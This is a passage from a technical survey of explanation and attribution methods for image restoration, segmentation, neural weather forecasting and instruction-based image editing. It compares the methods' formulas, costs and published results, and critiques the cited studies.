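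LAM is still in regular use, and designers of new networks tend to present wider maps as evidence that their networks make better use of the input, as in *HIMOSA* (2025), *UCAN* (2026) and *SP-MoMamba* (2026). *MultiAltitudeSR* (2026) applies a variant of LAM to drone pictures of farmland. It measures the radius that contains half of the attribution and converts it to a distance on the ground, so that pictures taken from different heights can be compared. The maps became broader at higher altitudes, where the input shows less detail, but stayed centred on the chosen region.

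### Using more of the picture can hurt

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, checked whether the extra pixels help. Their method is model-agnostic and works by perturbing the input, although Gu and Dong had thought perturbation a poor fit for super-resolution. These networks react strongly to disturbances, and a blacked-out square is unlike anything in their training data. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing a patch with a piece of another photograph that has the same kind of damage, such as the same level of noise.

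They cut a 256 by 256 input into 1,024 patches, try 500 replacements for each, and compute

effect of patch i = PSNR(original output) − average PSNR(outputs with patch i replaced)

The PSNR covers only the target region. A positive effect means that the patch made the region more accurate, and a negative effect means that it made the region less accurate. Hu and colleagues exclude the trivial answer by not perturbing patches inside the region and setting their effect to infinity instead.

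The full procedure takes 512,000 runs, or about ten hours for a large network. A faster version tries three replacements per patch, drops the patches that never change the PSNR by at least 0.01 decibels, and tries 50 replacements for each of the rest. On average it needs 4.9% of the runs, about 25,000, and its maps are 83% similar to the full procedure's by the researchers' own measure. A bigger obstacle for most users is that computing the PSNR requires the true image, which someone enlarging an old photograph doesn't have.

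Many patches reduced accuracy. For X-Restormer, a recent network, 38% of patches made the region more accurate and 28% made it less accurate. For DRLN, harmful patches outnumbered helpful ones, 28% to 24%. The threshold is low, so many of these effects are tiny, but some were large. In one picture, a single patch lowered SAN's PSNR by 4.98 decibels and RCAN's by 3.43, while the worst patch for a third network, SwinIR, lowered its PSNR by only 0.31. Hu and colleagues then raised RCAN's PSNR by 5.13 decibels by adjusting one pixel in its worst patch. They traced the weakness to a layer that compresses each feature map into a single number, and replacing that number with local averages greatly reduced the problem.

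How broad a map should be also depends on the task. When SwinIR enlarged images, 58% of patches had no effect on the region, but when it removed noise, 93% had none. The noise in these tests was independent from pixel to pixel, so distant parts of the picture were of little use.

These results are compatible with LAM because the two methods have different target scores. LAM measures contributions to edges, whether or not the edges are correct, and its published maps drop the sign. A patch that leads a network to draw false stripes would therefore score highly in LAM but negatively here. The results do, however, undermine the habit of treating a broad map as good in itself.

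### A clear picture as the baseline

A network that removes haze also returns an image of the same scene, and Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenize Image Patches*, adapted LAM to this task. They had built DehazeXL, a network for aerial pictures of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, and wanted to see how much of the picture it used. Their version makes nearly the opposite choices:

| | LAM | Dehazing version |
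|---|---|---|
| Target score | Edges and texture in a patch | Summed brightness of a patch |
| Baseline | Blurred copy of the input | Clear picture of the same scene |
| Path | Gradual sharpening | Even blend from clear to hazy |
| Pixels that always get zero | Those that blurring leaves unchanged | Those without haze |

Brightness is a more sensible target here, because haze is largely a change in brightness. Changes that cancel within the patch still don't show up in the sum, as with the two pixels in the earlier example. The baseline assumes that clear areas are easy to reproduce and need no explanation. It also requires a haze-free version of the same picture, which researchers have when they add the haze artificially.

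With a clear image as the baseline, the scores add up to the difference in the patch's brightness between the outputs for the hazy and clear inputs. A perfect dehazing network would return the same clear picture for both, so its scores would add up to zero. The total therefore reflects the haze the network fails to remove. LAM avoids this problem because its blurred baseline normally produces an output with weaker edges.

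Chen and colleagues report that DehazeXL's maps highlight haze-free regions and high-contrast textures. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which multiplies a pixel's score by the difference between the hazy and the clear picture at that pixel. A pixel with no haze must get zero, so the highlighted regions presumably contained at least a little. Chen and colleagues also found that networks that process a large picture in separate slices use only the area around the chosen region. Nothing outside a slice can affect the result inside it, so this finding is a useful check on the method but not much of a discovery.

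### The cow on the road

Segmentation gives every pixel of a picture a class, such as road, car or person. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding the smallest part of an object's surroundings that preserves the prediction for that object. In one example, the network labelled a photographed cow as a horse, and the resulting saliency map showed that the surroundings were responsible. The researchers attributed this to a bias in the training data, where horses are more likely than cows to appear on a road. When they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly.

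The user first picks a requested area R, here the cow, and a class c, here "horse". The method keeps everything inside R visible and replaces the rest of the picture with a plain colour. A mask M, with values between 0 and 1, then brings parts of the surroundings back. The method looks for the mask that minimises

λ · (size of M) + average over R of max( f(original) − f(perturbed), 0 )

where f is the network's score for class c at each pixel. The first term keeps the mask small. The second is a penalty for losing confidence in the class, and it disappears once the score is as high as it was in the original picture. If the object alone is enough, the best mask is empty. For the cow, the mask contains what the network needed to keep making its mistake.

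The grid saliency formula uses only the model's outputs, but Hoyer and colleagues find the mask by gradient descent in 80 to 100 steps, so the published method needs gradients. A black-box search is conceivable for very coarse masks. Their smallest mask was 4 by 4, which allows 65,536 combinations if every cell is either on or off.

The test of grid saliency used pictures of handwritten digits with one background texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In each training set, one digit always appeared with a particular texture, so networks learned to rely on that texture. Grid saliency put more than 90% of its attribution in the half containing it. Three gradient methods put about half there, no better than chance.

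They also studied street scenes from Cityscapes, a public collection of images from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Mistakes in labelling people in these scenes had a plausible cause. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell on bicycles.

| Actual class | Predicted class | Attribution on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% |
| Rider | Person | 10% |
| Person | Person | 3% |
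| Person | Rider | 18% |

The network seems to rely on a nearby bicycle to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, which usually works. Grid saliency only finds surroundings that support a prediction, so the map for "rider" would not show anything in the background that made "rider" less likely.

### Random masks and overlap

RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, does not need gradients. It draws a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random distance. Masking each pixel separately would create speckle that can confuse a network, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. After N masks, the score of a pixel is

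S(pixel) = [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(pixel)

Here I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image I with mask i applied, f is the target score, Mᵢ(pixel) is how visible the pixel is under that mask, and E[M] is the average visibility. A pixel scores highly if f tends to be high when the pixel is visible.

To extend RISE to segmentation, one only has to replace the class probability with another f. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, use the Dice score, a standard measure of overlap between two areas A and B:

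Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / ( |A| + |B| )

Within the region of interest, A is the area the network assigns to the class in the original image, and B is the area it assigns to that class in the masked image. If A has 100 pixels, B has 80 and they share 60, the score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. The method needs only the final labels, so it remains model-agnostic.

Hasany and colleagues used 2,000 masks, and therefore 2,000 runs of the model, for each explanation. Fewer masks tended to produce spurious spots. In their examples, the highlighted areas stayed near the chosen region, such as one of two birds. With Seg-Grad-CAM, an adaptation of Grad-CAM, they often didn't, because it gives each internal feature map a single weight for the whole picture and so loses information about location.

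RISE is not designed to avoid the trivial answer. Hiding the bird usually removes the label "bird", so the bird itself gets a high score. RISE maps are also coarse, and recent results for classifiers suggest that they get worse on very large pictures. In one comparison in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), the share of RISE maps whose highest point fell on the right area dropped to 25% at 8,192 pixels, while the share for the paper's own method stayed above 99%. LIME's heat maps can depend on the algorithm that cuts the picture into superpixels. *XAI-CLIP* (2026), which applies LIME, RISE and occlusion to medical segmentation, tested three such algorithms and got a different heat map from each.

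### The smallest region that is enough

MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", starts from the trivial answer, which is the object itself. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, first black out the rest of the image. If necessary, they then widen the visible area a few pixels at a time until the network's new segmentation has a Dice score above 0.9 compared with the original. In the second stage they prune this area, minimising its size and roughness while keeping the Dice score high.

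They call the method model-agnostic because it works on different types of network. Only the first stage meets the stricter definition, because the pruning uses 100 steps of gradient descent.

The comparison with RISE used three sets of images. The first number in each table cell is the Dice score when the network sees only the highlighted pixels. The second is the number of highlighted pixels divided by the number of pixels in the object, and lower is better. RISE has two columns because someone must choose the score above which a pixel counts as highlighted.

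| Pictures | RISE, cut-off 0.2 | RISE, cut-off 0.4 | MiSuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes with items of clothing | 0.995 / 26 | 0.98 / 5.8 | 0.97 / 0.63 |
| Organs in CT scans (U-Net) | 0.94 / 319 | 0.66 / 121 | 0.80 / 11 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.88 / 9.2 | 0.64 / 3.0 | 0.81 / 0.22 |

MiSuRe took 3.4 seconds per picture and RISE took 52. The comparison in the table somewhat favours MiSuRe, because its second stage directly optimises versions of the two quantities reported there. Even so, the difference in size is large.

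In everyday photographs, the network could recover most of an object's area from about 22% as many pixels as the object contains, mainly along its outline. In CT scans, it needed the organ and much of its surroundings, perhaps because neighbouring tissues look alike. In both kinds of image, the network generally needed more context, relative to object size, for smaller objects.

The result for outlines may have a flaw. Cutting a train out of a photograph and placing it on black leaves a sharp, train-shaped edge. The network may be following that edge rather than anything in the original picture, much like the classifier that mistakes an oval patch for a balloon. Repeating the test with blurred surroundings instead of black would help to settle this.

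### What to do with the region itself

| Method | Access | Treatment of the target region | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAM | Gradients | Scored for its detail, not its brightness | 100 gradient steps |
| Dehazing version of LAM | Gradients and a clear image | Scored only where there is haze | 100 gradient steps |
| Causal Effect Maps | Outputs and the true image | Left out | About 25,000 runs, or 512,000 in full |
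| Grid saliency | Gradients | Always visible, never scored | 80 to 100 gradient steps |
| RISE for segmentation | Outputs | Scored like everything else | 2,000 runs |
| MiSuRe | Outputs, then gradients | Starting point, then pruned | A few runs and 100 gradient steps |

Leaving the region out is the most direct solution, but it changes how a method divides credit. Suppose a network outputs "horse" only when both the animal and the road are visible. Grid saliency always keeps the animal visible, so it credits the road with the whole effect. Shapley values, starting from an empty picture, would give half the credit to each. Grid saliency's result suits someone who wants to know which surroundings misled the network, but it doesn't imply that the animal's shape played no part.

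### Organs as units

*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) applies Kernel SHAP to a network that marks lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans before radiotherapy. The network processes each scan in overlapping blocks, so running it thousands of times takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, the method perturbs only the part of the scan that can affect the chosen region, and reuses the stored result for any block that a perturbation leaves unchanged. This reuse saved between 15% and 30% of the computation. The method needs no gradients, but the user must control how the software splits up the scan.

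They compared several target scores, all using the network's own original segmentation as the reference, not a doctor's. Suppose a structure covers 100 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels). When a neighbouring organ is removed, the network still marks all 100 with the same confidence, but also marks 50 new ones. A true-positive score, which adds up the network's confidence in the original voxels, doesn't change. The Dice score falls from 1 to 200/250, or 0.8. A false-positive score responds only to the 50 new voxels. The same organ can therefore look irrelevant or important, depending on whether the user wants to know what the network relies on to mark the structure or what keeps it from marking voxels outside it.

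The choice of units also mattered. Using whole organs gave about nine units, for which Brioso and colleagues sampled 1,000 combinations. Nine units have only 512 combinations, so computing exact Shapley values would have taken fewer runs. Regular blocks gave several hundred units and needed 2,000 runs. To test the maps on eight patients' scans, the researchers removed units in order of their scores and tracked the target score. The regular blocks often did best, but they cut across anatomical boundaries and were harder to interpret. Whole organs were easier to interpret and worked particularly well for finding what drives false positives, once the researchers had put the target scores on a common scale.

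## Weather forecasts: attributing fields that change over time

A neural weather model also turns one set of maps into another, but the air moves between the input time and the forecast time. Moisture over Switzerland on Wednesday may have been over Spain on Monday, so the forecast for a chosen region may not depend mainly on the input pixels in that region.

Aurora, a global model from Microsoft, covers the world with a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. It predicts temperature, humidity, two components of wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure surface) at 13 pressure levels. That makes 65 maps, or about 67 million numbers, not counting any surface variables. Aurora takes as input two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own predictions as input, so a two-day forecast takes eight steps.

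An attribution for the last step alone would only relate the forecast for hour 48 to the forecast for hour 42, which is itself a product of the model. Gradient methods can go back to the original input by multiplying the effects of all the steps:

∇S = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J₈ᵀ · ∇τ

Here τ selects the target score from the final forecast, and Jₖ contains the derivatives of step k's outputs with respect to its inputs. The result includes effects that pass through the intermediate forecasts. Language models also take their own output as input, but re-scoring keeps that output fixed, so it excludes such effects.

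### From a question to a target score

Suppose a forecaster asks what drives humidity over the Alps in two days. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, present a tool that turns such questions into target scores for Aurora. The user chooses a variable (specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air), a pressure level (850 hPa, about 1,500 metres up), a box on the map and a lead time. One of their Alpine boxes measures 1.5° by 2.5°, or about 60 grid points. The target score is then

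S(X) = average over the box of humidity at 850 hPa in F⁸(X)

where X is the input and F⁸ means eight applications of Aurora.

Koprolin and colleagues' main example is Aurora's forecast of humidity around Zurich, starting from the weather at noon on 15 July 2024. Integrated Gradients, with a blurred copy of the weather as its baseline, gave positive scores to temperatures southeast of the city and negative scores to an area near Lyon. At longer lead times these patches faded, and stronger ones appeared over western France and northern Spain. The wind was blowing from there towards Zurich, so the model may be relying on the incoming air. The researchers warn that this kind of visual agreement doesn't establish a physical mechanism. They did check that the maps depend on what Aurora has learned, and the patterns disappeared when they replaced its weights with random numbers.

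### When noise moves the map

Raw gradient maps of deep networks tend to be speckled. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting maps point by point. This works well if the noise makes the score at each point fluctuate around the right value. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) found that in weather models the noise also shifts the whole pattern.

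The experiment used UNetRPP, a network that forecasts 21 variables over France in hourly steps, on a grid of 512 by 640 points about 2.5 km apart. The target score was rainfall averaged over a box around Paris, and the attribution covered the west-east wind at 250 hPa, roughly the height of the jet stream. Across 100 episodes of heavy rain, noise raised the forecast error by less than 1.5%, but the highest point of the attribution map moved by about 32 km for a one-hour forecast and by up to 115 km for a five-hour forecast.

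The design of neural networks is part of the cause. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small window and send the gradient back to the point that value came from. A little noise can make a neighbouring point the largest, which moves the gradient there. Noise can cause similar switches in attention layers, which set how much each location draws on the others. Each further forecast step probably adds another shift.

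WassersteinGrad averages positions instead. It takes the absolute values of each noisy map and scales them to add up to 1, like a pile of sand with a fixed weight. The distance W₂ between two piles comes from the cheapest way to move one into the shape of the other, where moving a grain costs its weight times the square of the distance. The combined map is the pile with the smallest total squared distance from all N noisy maps:

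μ* = argmin Σ W₂²(μ, μᵢ)

Suppose one noisy map has a single peak 10 km east of Paris and another has a single peak 30 km east. Their ordinary average has two peaks of half the height. WassersteinGrad produces a map with one peak 20 km east, slightly blurred because the fast version of the calculation adds some smoothing.

This is sensible if both peaks are the same feature in slightly different places. If the model is switching between two separate weather systems, the method could put the attribution in the empty space between them. Taking absolute values also loses the sign, so a second version multiplies the combined map by the original gradient to restore it.

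To measure faithfulness, Essafouri and colleagues removed between 1% and 15% of the grid points, highest-ranked first, and filled the gaps from the surrounding values. The score is the share of these removal levels at which removing the top-ranked points changed the Paris forecast more than removing random points did on average. The table shows the results for five-hour forecasts.

| Method | How it combines the gradients | Faithfulness |
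|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Average along a path from the climate average | 0.739 |
| VarGrad | Variance over noisy inputs | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad | Average over noisy inputs | 0.757 |
| WassersteinGrad with sign | Transport, then multiplied by the original gradient | 0.760 |
| WassersteinGrad | Transport | 0.762 |

The standard errors are between 0.013 and 0.018, so WassersteinGrad's advantage over SmoothGrad could easily be chance. Its gain in stability is clearer. According to the paper, the shape of its map changes about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's when noise is added to the input of a one-hour forecast. The paper's separate comparison of settings, on only 25 episodes, suggests a smaller gain of about six times at the default setting.

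Blurring is also an easy way to make maps stable. In the same comparison, the setting with the most smoothing produced the most stable maps, and a map that never changed would get a perfect stability score. Weather can respond strongly to small changes, so an unstable map is sometimes correct.

### Removing rain from the radar

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, compared attribution methods on a rain-forecasting network built by South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences. The network reads seven radar images taken ten minutes apart and labels every pixel as no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. The researchers removed the input regions that each method ranked highest, step by step, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. The forecasts worsened fastest when the regions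 were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients.

Like Hu and colleagues' method for restored images, this test measures accuracy, so it needs a record of the rain that actually fell. Measuring accuracy suits forecasters, but an attribution method will score worse if it highlights a misleading region.

Averaged over 75 cases, the maps also showed that the network uses an area about 150 km in radius, extending further to the west, where Korea's weather usually comes from. Rain moving at 60 km per hour covers 180 km in three hours, so the network's forecasts beyond three hours may be guesses. In one case, the scores were high along the edge of the radar's range, apparently because a storm was arriving from outside it. Kim and colleagues regarded this as an artefact. The four forecasters who tried the system found the attribution maps hard to understand and doubted that they would use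 them.

In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) ran a similar test on a small version of Aurora, using the Great Storm of 1987. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it according to what each neuron contributed. Masking the 1% of pixels with the highest relevance changed the pressure forecast over Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random pixels. Random masking is a fairly weak baseline, since masking the middle of the storm by hand might have changed the forecast as much, and the test covers only one storm.

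### A system with known equations

Removal tests show whether a forecast depends on a region, but not whether the real weather does. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied this question in Lorenz-63, a much simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles around one of two lobes, shaped like butterfly wings, and occasionally crosses to the other. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance. They then calculated the true rates of change from the equations and put them into the formulas of three families of methods, which gave each family its own correct answer.

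| Family | Score of input i | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | ∂f/∂xᵢ | Plain gradient |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | Input × Gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along a path | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values |

Methods agreed well with the answer for their own family and poorly with the answers for other families. Excluding one variant of relevance propagation, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one.

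*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) gives a simple example of why the families differ. Let f = x₁ − x₂, with the input at (1, −1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The gradient is (1, −1), because raising x₂ lowers the output. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1), because each input contributed 1 to the output of 2. Both are correct, but anyone who read the Integrated Gradients scores as advice and raised both inputs equally would not change the output. A forecaster deciding where an extra measurement would help most needs a score like the gradient, while a score like Integrated Gradients suits someone asking why today's forecast differs from the average.

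Higgs and colleagues also found that the explanations matched the equations worst inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependencies. The explanations matched the equations better near the crossing between the lobes, where forecasting was harder.

A larger experiment had a similar result. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, trained four networks on simulated convection and compared their gradients with exact ones from the simulation. The target was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. The true sensitivity lay upstream, in a band that moved towards the region as the target time approached. All four networks forecast well, but their gradient maps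 differed in how closely they matched the true ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was about 0.8 for the best network, 0.5 for another and 0.3 for the other two. One of the two networks that scored 0.3 had the second most accurate forecasts. Its gradients correctly predicted how it would respond to small changes in its input, so the maps accurately described a network that had learned the wrong physics.

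Results for full weather models are mixed. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison for the storm Xynthia in which an AI model and a physics-based model both traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow band of moisture. In another comparison, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold and lacked the expected sensitivity to upstream conditions.

### The cost of working without gradients

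Most of these methods need gradients. The exceptions are RISE, which GeoXplain also offers, and exact Shapley values, which take only 2³ = 8 model runs for the three inputs of Lorenz-63. Attributing a two-day Aurora forecast takes many more runs. GeoXplain's version of RISE builds its masks from squares 10° wide, masks one variable at a time and uses up to 1,024 masks. The table compares this method with gradient methods and with leave-one-out on the same 648 squares.

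| Method | Aurora steps for a two-day forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8 forward, 8 backward | A detailed map for every variable and level |
| Integrated Gradients, 64 points on the path | 512 forward, 512 backward | The same |
| Leave-one-out, five variables | 25,928 forward | One coarse map per variable |
| RISE, five variables | 40,960 forward | One coarse map per variable |

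RISE's maps are still noisy after this many runs. For single-step forecasts, maps from two independent sets of 1,024 masks had an average correlation of only 0.68. Koprolin and colleagues don't offer RISE for multi-step forecasts because of the computation it would require.

Perturbing regional models is more manageable. Cutting the French grid into 320 blocks and removing one block of one variable at a time takes 6,721 runs, or 33,605 steps for a five-hour forecast. Essafouri and colleagues computed a gradient map in 0.37 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor. A forward step alone must take less, so all the steps would take at most three and a half hours. The gradient for the same forecast would take about two seconds. The perturbed runs could be reused to explain the forecast for every town, variable and hour, but they would probably save time over gradients only after thousands of such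 explanations.

### Weather that could not happen

A bigger problem with those runs is that weather variables constrain one another, and a method that changes them separately gives the model inputs that break these constraints. Suppose the air at 850 hPa is at 15°C and holds 10 grams of water vapour per kilogram, which is about 80% relative humidity. Replacing only the temperature with an average of 5°C raises the relative humidity to about 156%, far above anything in the real atmosphere. Similarly, removing the low pressure at the centre of a storm leaves its winds circling without the pressure difference that sustains that motion.

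GeoXplain's version of RISE avoids sharp edges by fading the masked area into a blurred copy of the same field. But it changes only the later of Aurora's two input states, so a storm that was there six hours earlier can lose its winds but keep its pressure. The model's response to such an input may reveal little about how it handles real storms.

Gradient methods can also test a model on unrealistic weather. Integrated Gradients passes through blends of real and baseline weather that may never occur, and in Lorenz-63 the average state used as a baseline is also one the system doesn't visit. SmoothGrad and WassersteinGrad add independent noise at every grid point. If the wind varies by 60 metres per second across the map, the noise used by Essafouri and colleagues typically makes points 2.5 km apart differ by 17 metres per second. They call this noise "physically uninformed" and suggest replacing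 it with realistic disturbances. However, Mahapatra and Raj (2026) point out in *PhysXAI* that AI forecasts often break physical laws such as the conservation of mass. From the second step on, when a model's input is its own forecast, that input may therefore be slightly impossible even without any perturbation.

Higgs and colleagues recommend perturbing physically coherent groups of variables, such as a whole weather front. This would also reduce computation. With 12 weather systems as units, leave-one-out on a two-day forecast takes 13 runs, or 104 steps. But it is hard to construct a believable atmosphere without the front. Another option is to fill gaps with values from similar real states. When Higgs and colleagues did this for Shapley values in Lorenz-63, the pattern of scores came to resemble the plain gradient's, because the scores now measured how the forecast responds to small,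 realistic changes.

Hui and colleagues combined gradients from many training examples to find one pattern, spanning the whole map, for each El Niño forecast. They tested the patterns outside the network by perturbing the physical model of the Pacific that had supplied the network's training data. Perturbing that model along the pattern for an extreme El Niño generally produced a strong one ten months later, and the opposite perturbation could prevent one.

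## Image editing: which words of an instruction changed the picture

An image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", and returns an edited photograph. If the photograph stays the same, the units can be the words of the instruction. This instruction has seven words, so there are only 2⁷ = 128 ways to keep some and drop the rest. But the output is a picture, so the user needs a single number that measures how much two edits differ.

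*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) tested a method called gSMILE on this instruction and others like it. Many of the instructions describe scenes for testing self-driving cars, such as a street in fog or at night. The method needs only the editor's inputs and outputs. *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) first applied it to image editing.

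### From dropped words to scores

gSMILE first edits the photograph with the full instruction. This edit, a snowy version of the scene, is the reference. The method then drops words at random and runs the editor on the same photograph with each shortened instruction. In Dehghani's examples, "to make snowing" still produced snow, while "Transform the to it" did not. Such fragments are unlike anything people normally ask for, so they have the same weakness as the impossible weather in the previous section. Dehghani suggests that future versions could replace words instead of only dropping them.

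Next, DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, turns each edited picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The target score for version j is the distance between its embedding and the embedding of the reference:

Δⱼ = W( e(reference), e(edit j) )

Here e is the embedding and W is the Wasserstein distance, the work needed to move one pile of sand into the shape of another. WassersteinGrad also uses this distance.

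Versions of the instruction that stay close to the original get more weight. gSMILE measures closeness with the Word Mover's Distance, which finds the cheapest way to move the words of one text onto the words of another. Moving between words with similar meanings costs little. If δⱼ is this distance, the weight is

wⱼ = exp( −(δⱼ / σ)² )

where a smaller σ makes the weight fall faster. Finally, gSMILE fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, with the picture distance in place of a class probability. It minimises

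(1/J) · Σ wⱼ · ( θ₀ + θ₁z₁ⱼ + … + θ₇z₇ⱼ − Δⱼ )²

where J is the number of versions, zᵢⱼ records whether version j keeps word i, and θ₁ to θ₇ are the words' scores. (One passage of the thesis derives the weights from the picture distances instead. That would give the least weight to the versions that changed the picture most.)

### How to read the sign

Because the target score is a distance from the full edit, an important word gets a negative coefficient. Suppose that only "make" and "snowing" matter. The distance is 0 with both words, 0.1 without "make", 0.8 without "snowing" and 0.9 without either. The surrogate is then

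Δ = 0.9 − 0.1 · make − 0.8 · snowing

Keeping "snowing" brings the picture 0.8 closer to the full edit. A coefficient near zero usually means the word makes little difference, and a positive one means keeping the word tends to move the picture away from the full edit. In Dehghani's charts, "snowing" has the highest weight, so she presumably reversed or dropped the sign, but she doesn't say which. Dropping the sign would make a word that works against the edit look like one that supports it.

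A word that the edit needs can also get a small coefficient. Suppose the instruction is "Remove the man's hat", and "hat" without "remove" makes the editor draw a bigger hat. The distances might be 0 with both words, 0.5 with "remove" alone, 0.8 with "hat" alone and 0.5 with neither. With equal weights, "remove" gets −0.4 and "hat" only −0.1, because adding "hat" lowers the distance by 0.5 when "remove" is present but raises it by 0.3 when "remove" is absent. The edit needs both words, but a linear surrogate can't represent that.

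### What the tests measured

Dehghani tested the image editors InstructPix2Pix, Img2Img-Turbo (which edits in a single step) and Diffusers-Inpaint (which redraws parts of a picture). The table gives the main results.

| Test | Compared with | InstructPix2Pix | Img2Img-Turbo | Diffusers-Inpaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ten instructions on one picture (AUROC) | Human labels | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
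| Accuracy, one instruction on ten pictures (AUROC) | Human labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Stability (Jaccard index) | Explanation after a tiny change to the instruction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Consistency (standard deviation, lower is better) | Repeated explanations | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Fidelity (weighted R²) | The measured picture distances | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

Accuracy here means agreement with human labels. For each instruction, Dehghani labelled the keywords 1 and the other words 0. If each keyword is paired with each other word, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the keyword scores higher, so guessing gives 0.5. Each explanation used 30 perturbations. The AUROC measures plausibility, so a score of 1.00 is impressive but doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. If an editor ignored the word "snowing", a faithful explanation would give that word a low score and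 do badly on this test. Diffusers-Inpaint may be such an editor, because Dehghani describes its editing as poor.

To test stability, she added "###" to the end of ten instructions and compared the words highlighted before and after using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either. To test consistency, she repeated the explanation of the snow instruction 1,000 times. The thesis gives Diffusers-Inpaint a variance of 0.0776 and a standard deviation of 0.0060, which is impossible, but the figures fit if swapped, as in the table. Both tests measure whether the explanation is reproducible, not whether it is right, so a method that always highlighted the longest word would do well on them.

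Fidelity is the only one of the four measures that compares the explanation with the editor's behaviour. It is the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in picture distance that the surrogate explains, with 1 as a perfect fit. Diffusers-Inpaint reached 0.13, barely above the average of about 0.11 that a regression on random numbers would reach with seven words and 64 versions. Fidelity is also calculated on the same versions the surrogate was fitted to, which favours small samples. For InstructPix2Pix, it was 0.78 with 32 versions and 0.51 with 256. For Img2Img-Turbo, it varied between 0.39 and 0.62 without a clear trend.

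The run with 256 versions is also odd because seven words allow only 128 different versions, so at least half of the 256 were repeats. Running each of the 128 once would have been enough to compute exact Shapley values without a surrogate.

Dehghani also reworded snow instructions across ten pictures, this time using LIME for the explanations. Nouns and adjectives had more consistent scores than "-ing" forms and phrases such as "make it". This may help someone choose how to phrase an instruction, though it's hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the editor and how much from the explanation.

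### What the Wasserstein distance compares

A Wasserstein distance compares two samples or distributions, but gSMILE has only one picture for each version of the instruction. The original SMILE didn't have this problem. Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, surrounded the original input and each perturbed input with a cloud of random samples, then compared the clouds. For a single feature, the distance is

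W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each cloud at or below x. SMILE used this distance only for the weights. *gSMILE* also made it the target score.

The clouds are meant to make SMILE harder to fool. In one test, the researchers built a model to trick explanation methods into highlighting an unrelated feature. That feature received 99.6% of LIME's attribution, 32% of SMILE's and 25% of SHAP's. Dehghani cites this robustness as a reason for building on SMILE, but gSMILE doesn't surround each instruction with a cloud, so the result may not apply to it.

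The two samples in gSMILE are most likely the coordinates of the two embeddings, with each coordinate treated as one draw. Dehghani defines n as the dimensionality of the embedding, and Dehghani and colleagues illustrate their significance test with one-dimensional lists. The Wasserstein function in SafeML, an earlier library by Aslansefat and others, also takes two one-dimensional samples, according to its *Python API reference*, though gSMILE may use different code.

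If this is right, the distance ignores which coordinate holds which value. In one dimension, the cheapest way to move the sand is to match the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on:

W = ( (1/n) · Σ |a₍ₖ₎ − b₍ₖ₎|ᵖ )^(1/p)

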